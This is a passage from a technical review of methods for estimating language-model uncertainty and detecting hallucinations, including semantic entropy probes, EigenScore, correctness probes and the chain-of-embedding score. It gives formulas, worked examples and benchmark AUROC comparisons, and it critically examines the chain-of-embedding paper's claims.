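| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B: perplexity | Qwen2.5 7B: share of steps | Qwen2.5 7B: STEP | Llama 3 8B: perplexity | Llama 3 8B: share of steps | Llama 3 8B: STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.534 | 0.706 | 0.759 | 0.495 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
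| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.561 | 0.730 | 0.769 | 0.491 | 0.773 | 0.817 |
| Belebele (reading) | 0.549 | 0.787 | 0.842 | 0.537 | 0.873 | 0.919 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.584 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.487 | 0.845 | 0.892 |

STEP also beat chain-of-embedding in every test. Its lead over the share of steps shows that the size of the probabilities matters, not only their order. Its lead over perplexity is less informative, because Yu and colleagues calculated perplexity over the whole generated text, where the wording of the reasoning can hide any doubt about the answer.

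The probability of the chosen option after the last step alone would be a more informative baseline, but the paper does not report it. Its test of different weightings suggests that this baseline would do well. With Llama, AUROC rose with β until β reached about 5 to 10, then levelled off. In a trace of five steps, a β of 10 gives the last step 86% of the weight, so the earlier steps may add little once the last one is known. The weighted score beat the plain average by at most 0.008 in the main tests, so the choice of weights made little difference.

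### Where uncertainty ends, how often it rises and how far it falls

Of the three measures, uncertainty at the end of a trace has the strongest evidence as a sign of correctness, especially on hard questions. The number of times uncertainty rises is also a reproducible signal, but it depends partly on the overall level of uncertainty and the length of the trace. The total drop in uncertainty is the least dependable, because it also depends on how uncertain the model was at the start.

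Attempts to predict errors before a trace ends also suggest that late steps matter. In Zhao's pilot, checking only the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap. In Cochran's runs with Qwen, the same check recovered 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500.

The pattern is similar for models that search the web over many steps. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five such models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The confidence the models stated at the last step predicted task success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal was above 0.60, probably because the models often abandoned one line of search for another. These results support waiting until the end to estimate uncertainty, but not using final entropy in particular, because the maximum token entropy over all steps was more often the best summary than the last value.

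Combining measurements along the trace can improve calibration without improving the ranking of answers. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) updated an estimate of eventual success as each new score arrived. In all nine of their main settings, their probabilities were closer to the actual outcomes than those of a simple moving average. But their method had a higher AUROC than the best simple baseline in only one setting. Some of these baselines used the length of the trace. Features of the text or hidden states improved the ranking more often.

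In *EDIS*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result for counting sharp increases in token entropy along a solution. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from a small mathematics model and chose the answer by a vote that gave more weight to solutions with fewer increases. The vote chose the right answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% when the weights came from average token entropy.

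However, one of the two counts includes every token whose entropy is well above the lowest value so far. That lowest value soon approaches zero because fluent text contains many predictable tokens. After that, the count is the number of high-entropy tokens, which grows with the length of the solution. Average entropy does not grow with length in this way, so part of the improvement may come from favouring shorter solutions.

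## Semantic entropy probes and EigenScore

Computing semantic entropy takes about ten extra answers per question and usually a second model to compare them. If a model's hidden states already contain the same information, a calculation that uses less compute could replace some of this work. A semantic entropy probe estimates semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single answer. EigenScore still needs several answers, but it compares their hidden states directly, so it needs no second model. Neither method tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer or over the course of the text.

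### Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train the probe in four steps:

1. The model answers each training question with greedy decoding, and the researchers store the hidden state of one token after one layer.
2. The model answers the question ten more times at temperature 1, and the researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy of these answers.
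3. They divide the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group.
4. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from the hidden state.

The threshold between the groups is the value γ that makes each group as uniform as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}\left(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}}\right)^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}\left(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}}\right)^2\right]$$

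Here $H_j$ is the semantic entropy of question j, and $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the group averages. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. A threshold between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.21, and any other split gives at least 1.25. The trained probe outputs a probability of high entropy, so it can still rank answers within each group.

The training target comes from the model's own samples, so training requires no correctness labels or reference answers. It does require many samples: for short answers, Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions, which took 20,000 samples plus the comparisons between them. Once the probe is trained, estimating uncertainty for a new question takes only one answer and one small calculation.

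The probes were tested on every layer at two token positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. At the end of short answers, they separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 in the later layers, depending on the model and question set. They did only slightly worse at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For full-sentence answers, the AUROC peaked more often in the middle layers, probably because the last layers mainly determine the next token, which in a sentence often depends on grammar.

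Some of this performance comes from easy cues, such as the type of question. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, the probe for Llama 2 7B did well even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no questions, which have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy. To check that the probe measures more than the type of question, they gave the same model trivia questions with a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage lowered the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training prompts had contained no passages. A passage also changes the format of the prompt, so the test does not fully rule out that the probe was responding to the format.

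### Semantic entropy or correctness as the target

A correctness probe uses the same hidden states but is trained on labels for whether each answer was right. On questions from the dataset used for training, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the semantic entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.020 below to 0.028 above the correctness probe's.

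The gap between the two probes was larger on new tasks. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one of four question sets and tested it on the other three. The semantic entropy probe now scored higher than the correctness probe in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas a correctness probe may learn which topics in its training set the model tends to get wrong. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still did better than either probe.

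A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would also miss confident errors, because semantic entropy misses them. Training a probe on correctness labels can help, because the labels mark such errors as wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) compared sampled semantic entropy with a correctness probe on trivia questions. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 against 0.750). The probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma 3 4B.

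Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, but the probe gave them different scores. Combining the two signals improved the average AUROC on all three question sets in the study. For Ministral on biomedical questions, a system using only entropy scores had to decline nearly every question to bring its error rate below 15%. With the probe added, the system could meet that limit while answering a useful share of the questions.

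The contrast is sharper on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy there, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. Semantic entropy was computed from five samples at temperature 0.7, so more varied sampling might have raised its score somewhat.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample ten answers at temperature 0.5 and represent each one by the hidden state of its last token after the middle layer. From each of these vectors they subtract the average of its own coordinates. They then build a matrix Σ with one row and one column per answer, in which each entry is the inner product of two answers' vectors. With K answers, the score is

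$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det\left(\Sigma+\alpha I\right)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. Each measures how far the vectors extend in one of K perpendicular directions, and the determinant is their product. The constant α, set to 0.001, keeps the determinant above zero when answers are identical. A higher score means more varied answers and thus more uncertainty.

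In this example, two answers have vectors of length 1 after the subtraction. The example uses base-10 logarithms because they match the scores that Chen and colleagues report.

| Vectors | Inner product | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.99 | 1.991 and 0.011 | −0.83 |
| Scattered (perpendicular) | 0 | 1.001 and 1.001 | 0.00 |

The similar vectors extend almost entirely in one direction, so their second eigenvalue is close to zero and lowers the score.

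Real cases from LLaMA-7B follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues flag an answer if its score is above −1.74. Asked where Canada's Highway of Heroes starts and ends, the model gave many different routes. The score was −1.05, so the method caught the error. Asked who the United States won its independence from, the model alternated between "england" and "great britain". The score was −2.23, so the method correctly accepted the answer despite the varied wording. But when asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, the model wrongly named the Detroit Red Wings ten times. The method missed this error because the score was −2.63, the same as for ten identical correct answers to another question.

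The formula resembles the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional form of the bell curve. For vectors with d coordinates and covariance matrix C, that entropy is

$$H=\frac{1}{2}\log\det C+\frac{d}{2}\left(\log 2\pi+1\right)$$

Apart from constants, both formulas are the logarithm of a determinant, which grows with the volume the vectors occupy. Chen and colleagues therefore describe EigenScore as the entropy of the answers in the space of hidden states.

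The match is only approximate because a Gaussian's covariance measures deviations from the average vector, whereas EigenScore never subtracts that average. Whatever the answers have in common therefore stays in the matrix. The ten Red Wings answers still had one eigenvalue of 5.23, and the other nine equalled α, so the lowest scores depend mostly on the choice of α.

In the original tests, EigenScore did best on questions about a given passage. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, its AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.641 for perplexity and 0.748 for a score based on word overlap between the answers. On trivia questions, perplexity scored slightly higher than EigenScore, at 0.836 compared with 0.827. Chen and colleagues also clipped extreme values in the hidden states to make overconfident answers less uniform, but this raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012.

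They also report that EigenScore beat semantic entropy by 0.06 to 0.13 on CoQA, though they copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper. In a later study, *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues ran both methods on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four question sets, and found almost no difference. The models' average AUROCs were 0.752 to 0.771 for EigenScore and 0.747 to 0.775 for discrete semantic entropy. The team marked answers by word overlap with the reference, which may distort the comparison because EigenScore correlates with answer length.

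Their own variant replaces the determinant with an effective rank. It takes the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, which measure how far the states spread in different directions, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the exponential of their entropy. Ten identical vectors give 1, and ten perpendicular vectors of equal length give 10, so the result is easier to interpret as a number of distinct meanings. The variant had the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 tests, but its average lead over EigenScore was at most 0.006 for any model.

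### Fabricated details in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes to flag individual entities, such as names, dates and citations, as the model writes a long answer. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labeled each entity in the training answers as supported or not.

The probe uses each token's hidden state in a late layer to calculate the probability that the token is fabricated. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. Unlike a linear probe, these adapters can change the model's output.

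The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains prompts for long answers on general topics, HealthBench contains prompts for long answers on medical topics, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH.

| Questions | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
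| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
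| MATH | 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the linear probe beat the best of the three uncertainty scores by 0.09 to 0.23. Its advantage was less consistent elsewhere. With the 8B model, token entropy did better than the probe on trivia, and semantic entropy did slightly better than the probe on mathematics.

The probes' lead over the uncertainty scores on long answers may come partly from the labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test with inserted errors, the labeling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same procedure labeled the training and test answers, so the probes could learn its biases, while the uncertainty scores could not. For example, it counted an entity as fabricated when the search found too little evidence, which could teach a probe to flag obscure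 names.

On long answers, even the LoRA probes caught only about 70% of fabricated entities while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

Probes trained on long answers transferred well to trivia, scoring less than 0.05 below probes trained on trivia. The gap was about 0.10 when trivia probes were tested on long answers. The LoRA probes also worked on text from other models, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This suggests that, like the second-model probes of Tan and colleagues, they detect implausible content more than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. *FacLens* (2025) reports similar transfer between models for a probe that uses only the question.

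### Predicting correctness before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything. They averaged the states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and, separately, for those it got wrong. The difference between the averages is a direction w, and the score of a new hidden state h is its position along that direction:

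$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The team found the direction on trivia questions and tested it on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a separate model's embeddings of the question text, so it had no access to the answering model's hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

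| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question-text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The text classifier did at least as well on trivia for five of the six models but usually transferred worse. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about the model's own abilities that the question text does not. Some of that information concerns refusals. Several models answered "I don't know" to some questions. These answers counted as wrong, and the questions had especially low scores.

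Finding the direction also takes few labels. About 160 labeled questions gave solid results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a similar method that scores finished answers. With fifty labeled examples, it reached an AUROC of 0.693, well above the AUROC of log-probability.

The directions failed on GSM8K mainly because they transferred poorly, since those trained and tested on the same question set worked reasonably well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained pre-answer probes on mathematics and programming problems and got AUROCs above 0.7 in most settings. But on programming problems, a classifier that used only the words of the question sometimes did nearly as well or better. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the classifier scored 0.83 and the probe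 0.81.

Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the signal remained in a non-linear form. Success may also depend more on what happens during the reasoning, which no probe can measure beforehand.

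### Probes that detect the task instead of the error

A probe can score well by recognising the model's type of task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a set of answers to questions, summaries and texts written from structured data, all based on supplied material. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the structured-data texts contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged all the structured-data texts and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, while the published figure for semantic entropy probes on this set was 0.714.

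The team trained a linear probe to detect hallucinations. Its AUROC was 0.795 over all three tasks together, but only 0.638 to 0.690 within each task, and it fell to 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The other detectors they transferred did little better, but they did not transfer semantic entropy probes. Kossen and colleagues had measured those probes' advantage on new tasks only between sets of factual questions.

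These methods can also fail when a model's training data contains misleading patterns. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic facts. When the facts contained strong spurious correlations, perplexity, entropy scores and linear probes all detected errors with low precision.

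## Chain-of-embedding: the method and its original results

Chain-of-embedding scores a single answer by how the model's hidden states change from the first layer to the last. It doesn't need the labeled examples that correctness probes require or the several answers that EigenScore compares. Wang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and the University of Macau, presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

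### From hidden states to a path

Suppose an answer has T tokens and the model has L layers, so each token has L + 1 hidden states. The method averages the hidden states over the tokens of the answer, one layer at a time:

$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad \ell = 0, 1, \dots, L$$

The resulting series of L + 1 vectors is the chain-of-embedding. The first vector, $\bar{h}^{(0)}$, is the average of the answer tokens' starting vectors, so it depends only on which words the answer contains. Attention adds information about the question in later layers.

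The chain follows the average of the token vectors, so the movements of individual tokens can cancel out. If a layer moves the vectors of two tokens by equal amounts in opposite directions, their average stays the same. The path of the average can therefore be much shorter than the paths of the individual tokens.

Each step from one layer to the next has a length and an angle:

$$M_\ell = \left\lVert \bar{h}^{(\ell+1)} - \bar{h}^{(\ell)} \right\rVert, \qquad A_\ell = \arccos\frac{\bar{h}^{(\ell+1)} \cdot \bar{h}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{(\ell+1)}\rVert\,\lVert \bar{h}^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

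The length is the Euclidean distance between the two states. The angle is measured at the origin, between the arrows to the two states, so it is different from the bend in the path. For example, a path from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and back reverses completely, but both of its angles are zero because all the states lie in the same direction from the origin. Wang and colleagues use this angle because its cosine is a common measure of how similar two embeddings are in meaning.

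An answer whose first and last states are far apart will tend to have a longer path. To correct for this, the method divides each length by the direct distance from first state to last, $M_{\text{direct}}$, and each angle by the direct angle between them, $A_{\text{direct}}$. It then averages over the layers:

$$\text{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{direct}}}, \qquad \text{Ang} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{A_\ell}{A_{\text{direct}}}$$

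Multiplying Mag by the number of layers gives the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance from its start to its end. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and higher for any detour. A high Mag can therefore come from a long path or from a start and an end that are close together.

Take a model with two layers whose averaged states are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

| Movement | Length | Angle |
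|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 1.00 | 45° |
| (1, 1) to (0, 2) | 1.41 | 45° |
| Direct, from (1, 0) to (0, 2) | 2.24 | 90° |

The scaled lengths are 1/2.24 and 1.41/2.24, so Mag, their average, is 0.54. The scaled angles are both 45/90, so Ang is 0.50. The path is 8% longer than the straight line between its ends, and its angles add up to the direct angle.

### Longer detours and smaller angles

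Wang and colleagues treat the series of hidden states across a transformer's layers as the model's path of thought, citing evidence that the lower layers mostly encode word forms and grammar while the higher layers encode meaning. They expected right and wrong answers to take different paths because of a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On their reading, correct thinking tends to be slower and less direct than the thinking that produces mistakes.

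To check the idea, the researchers compared Qwen2-7B's right and wrong answers on four question sets: MATH (competition mathematics), TheoremQA (problems that require a theorem from mathematics, science or finance), MMLU and Belebele. On all four, right answers had a higher Mag and a lower Ang. When the researchers projected the average paths onto two dimensions, the paths for both right and wrong answers moved far away from the start and the end before returning, with a larger detour for right answers.

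The team writes that the distributions for right and wrong answers do not overlap. If so, a score built from the two features should rank answers almost perfectly, but the team's two scores have AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.77 for this same model.

The analogy with fast and slow thinking adds little support to the measurements. Every token passes through the same layers, so a longer path of hidden states does not mean that the model spent more time or computation on the answer. The analogy also gives no reason to expect smaller angles for correct answers. Wang and colleagues interpret the larger angles of wrong answers as instability, but slow, indirect thinking could have explained the opposite result. Even in humans, a quick answer is a poor sign of error, because people answer easy questions quickly and correctly.

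The score could still work even if the analogy is wrong, since it needs only a consistent difference between right and wrong answers. The method needs no labels in use, but its designers relied on answers from one model, Qwen2-7B, marked right or wrong, to decide that longer detours and smaller angles should count as signs of confidence. The same model and the four question sets also appear in the main tests, so those tests are not fully independent of the design.

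### Combining the length and the angle

The simpler of the two scores subtracts the scaled angles from the scaled lengths. It is called CoE-R because it uses ordinary real numbers:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{direct}}} - \frac{A_\ell}{A_{\text{direct}}}\right) = \text{Mag} - \text{Ang}$$

In the example, CoE-R is 0.54 − 0.50, or 0.04. A higher score means more confidence. Wang and colleagues point out that, with subtraction, an abnormally large value of one feature can swamp the other.

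Their second score, CoE-C, uses complex numbers, which can represent arrows in a plane. Each layer-to-layer step becomes an arrow with length $M_\ell$ and direction $A_\ell$. The score is the length of the average arrow:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} M_\ell\, e^{iA_\ell}\right| = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\left(\sum_{\ell} M_\ell\cos A_\ell\right)^2 + \left(\sum_{\ell} M_\ell\sin A_\ell\right)^2}$$

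Both angles in the example are 45°, so the two arrows point the same way and their lengths add. CoE-C is (1 + 1.41)/2, or 1.21.

Unlike CoE-R, CoE-C does not divide the lengths by the direct distance. Doubling the length of every hidden state would therefore double CoE-C but leave CoE-R unchanged. However, the algorithm in the paper's appendix does divide each length by the direct distance, which would change the example's score from 1.21 to 0.54. The paper does not specify which version produced its results.

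CoE-C also treats angles very differently from CoE-R. It depends on the differences between the angles at different layers, not on their overall level, because adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the length of their average unchanged. In the example, CoE-C would be 1.21 whether both angles were 10° or both were 80°. It would fall to 0.87 if one angle were 0° and the other 90°, even though their average would be 45°, between those two cases.

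This is a problem for the claim that CoE-C reflects the same finding as CoE-R, that wrong answers have larger angles. Wang and colleagues argue that CoE-C falls when an angle grows, but they change only one angle and hold the others fixed. They also assume that the change is large compared with the differences between angles within one path. If the angles of wrong answers are larger by a similar amount at every layer, CoE-C cannot detect the difference.

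Some later work uses a different formula. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) adapts chain-of-embedding to the KV cache, the stored attention data that a model reuses while generating text. It describes CoE-C as a sum of complex numbers, with the length as the real part and the angle as the imaginary part. With the same averaging, this version gives 1.44 in the example, and larger angles always raise the score, contrary to the original hypothesis. Results reported as CoE-C may therefore come from different calculations.

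### What "output-free" means

Wang and colleagues call the method output-free because it uses neither the answer's text nor its token probabilities. The model must still write the answer first, since the chain is an average over the answer's tokens. The pre-answer probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, by contrast, can estimate the chance of success from the question alone.

The chain includes the last hidden states, which determine the token probabilities, so the method still uses some of the information behind the output. It also adds information from the earlier layers.

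### The main tests

The tests covered seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The models used greedy decoding and wrote out their reasoning before answering, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Nearly all answers finished within the limit, and the lowest completion rate was 93.5%, for Llama 3 8B on MATH. The chain averages the hidden states over the whole output, including the reasoning.

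The six question sets covered mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), reasoning (CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA), knowledge (MMLU), and reading comprehension (Belebele). The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven models and includes the best of the ten baselines in each area.

| Area | Maximum probability | Token entropy | Best baseline | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.661 (token entropy) | 0.694 | 0.752 |
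| Reasoning | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.552 (token entropy) | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.561 (altered prompts) | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Understanding | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.593 (EigenScore) | 0.665 | 0.650 |

CoE-C beat token entropy in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and area. The exception was Qwen2 72B on reading comprehension, where token entropy scored 0.776 and CoE-C scored 0.749. CoE-C beat all ten baselines in 24 combinations, and CoE-R did so in 21. Results for the two largest models were among the best, with CoE-C scoring 0.794 for Llama 3 70B and 0.843 for Qwen2 72B in mathematics.

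The advantage is consistent, but the scores are far too inaccurate to serve as a filter. CoE-C's average FPR95 was 73% in mathematics and 84% to 88% in the other areas. These results also come from the method's own developers. Other researchers now use the method as a baseline, as in *Beyond Scalars* (2026), but several later tests did not reproduce its advantage.

Wang and colleagues report AUROC gains over the strongest baseline of 9.8 points in mathematics, 8.4 in reasoning, 7.8 in knowledge and 7.2 in understanding, on a scale of 0 to 100. The mathematics gain should be 9.1 points, because they compared their result with the altered-prompts method, which scored 65.4, when token entropy scored 66.1. They also used whichever of their two scores, CoE-C or CoE-R, did better in each area. A user has to choose one in advance, which lowers the average gain over the four areas to 7.7 points for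 CoE-C and 6.5 for CoE-R.

The baselines were not especially strong. Four of them (maximum probability, perplexity, token entropy and temperature scaling) are different summaries of the same next-token distributions, and their average AUROCs were within 0.012 of one another in every area. All four average over the entire response, which dilutes any uncertainty about the final answer. The probability of the final answer alone might have been a much better baseline, particularly on multiple-choice questions, but the team did not test it.

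Another baseline, energy, which uses the overall level of the logits, was close to chance in every area. So was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each of five runs and measures how much the output probabilities change. P(True), the self-check from Kadavath and colleagues, was also near chance, with an average AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52. The team's P(True) prompt left out the labelled examples that the *Nature* study had included.

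The remaining baselines compare or average several answers, and the team sampled only five per question. The altered-prompts method inserts random spaces and tabs into the question and measures how many words the resulting answers share. In a side test of two ways to reword prompts and two ways to compare answers, no combination was best throughout. EigenScore, for which Chen and colleagues had used ten answers, averaged 0.479 in mathematics, slightly worse than chance. The paper discusses semantic entropy but does not include it among the ten baselines.

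### The length and the angle separately

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, gives a clearer picture of the two scores. Wang and colleagues tested the scaled length and the scaled angle separately on four of the smaller models. For the angle, smaller values count as more confident. The AUROCs in mathematics were:

| Model | Length alone | Angle alone | CoE-R | CoE-C |
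|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.509 | 0.659 | 0.642 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.289 | 0.384 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.757 | 0.681 | 0.758 | 0.767 |

For Qwen1.5 7B, the angle alone scored far below chance because wrong answers usually had smaller angles than right ones, the reverse of the pattern found for Qwen2 7B. CoE-R subtracts the angle, so its AUROC fell to 0.384, and a user who trusted it would have withheld the better answers. CoE-R also scored below the best baseline for this model in the other three areas.

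This failure accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two scores in mathematics. Averaged over the other six models, CoE-R reaches 0.745 and CoE-C 0.749. But the failure is serious for a label-free method, because someone applying CoE-R to a new model cannot know which direction the angle will take without marking some answers.

The direction of length's effect also varies by model. For Llama 2 7B, length alone performed at chance in mathematics and slightly below chance, at 0.466, in understanding. The hypothesis of longer detours (Mag) and smaller angles (Ang) therefore describes some models better than others.

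Wang and colleagues conclude that combining the two components helps, because the better of CoE-R and CoE-C beat both components in 14 of 16 settings. CoE-R did so in 9 settings and CoE-C in 7. The gains were often small. For Qwen2 7B in mathematics, length alone scored 0.757 and CoE-R scored 0.758.

CoE-C is often close to a measure of length alone. For Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Qwen2, its AUROC is within 0.024 of the AUROC for length in all twelve settings. The formula would produce this result if the angles were similar at most layers, because the arrows would then point in nearly the same direction and their lengths would add up. CoE-C probably did well on Qwen1.5 7B because it depends little on angle, the feature that had reversed.

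Llama 2 is the exception, with CoE-C beating length alone by 0.011 to 0.127. Llama 2's angles may vary more from layer to layer. Alternatively, if the team ran the published formula, CoE-C may have done better because it used raw lengths.

### Harder questions and unfamiliar data

Two of the areas each contain an easier and a harder question set. With Qwen2 7B, chain-of-embedding had a slight edge over the baselines on the easier sets, school arithmetic and everyday reasoning, and a much larger one on the harder sets, competition mathematics and TheoremQA. The paper shows this comparison in a chart without numerical values. Wang and colleagues suggest that harder questions lead to more complex paths, which contain more information. The edge could also grow because the baselines get weaker. Hard problems need long solutions, and the average token probability of a long solution is less informative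 about the answer.

For Llama 3 8B, the paper gives separate figures for several question sets. CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.698 on GSM8K and 0.752 on MATH, which fits the claim. The model's overall mathematics figure is exactly the average of these two. If the reasoning figure is also an average, the AUROCs on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, would be only 0.583 for CoE-R and 0.512 for CoE-C, which is almost no better than guessing for CoE-C.

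These separate figures come from a comparison with two trained detectors, ITI and MIND, also on Llama 3 8B. ITI uses features from the model's attention modules and was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. MIND is trained on hallucinated text about Wikipedia topics.

| Questions | ITI | MIND | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.747 |
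| GSM8K | 0.475 | 0.513 | 0.698 | 0.712 |
| MATH | 0.460 | 0.507 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| TheoremQA | 0.484 | 0.440 | 0.679 | 0.605 |

ITI did best on the questions it had been trained on, and both detectors dropped to about chance or below on the others. Chain-of-embedding kept most of its accuracy, which is the best evidence in the paper for a label-free approach. On TruthfulQA, where confident errors are common, CoE-C still did about as well as MIND.

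However, the test puts the trained detectors at a disadvantage. Both learned to recognise factual errors, and a mistake in algebra may affect the hidden states quite differently. A fairer comparison would use a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. The results show that detectors of factual errors transfer badly to mathematics, which is consistent with other probes' failures to transfer. They do not show that chain-of-embedding beats a probe trained for the task.

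Wang and colleagues also tested the method on school arithmetic problems in eleven languages. With Llama 3 8B, it outperformed the baselines in almost all of them, including Bengali, for which models have relatively little training text. They also plotted each AUROC against the share of questions the model had answered correctly, and found no marked drop when nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. Since AUROC does not depend on that share, this mainly rules out a failure on very easy or very hard question sets.

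### What the robustness proof covers

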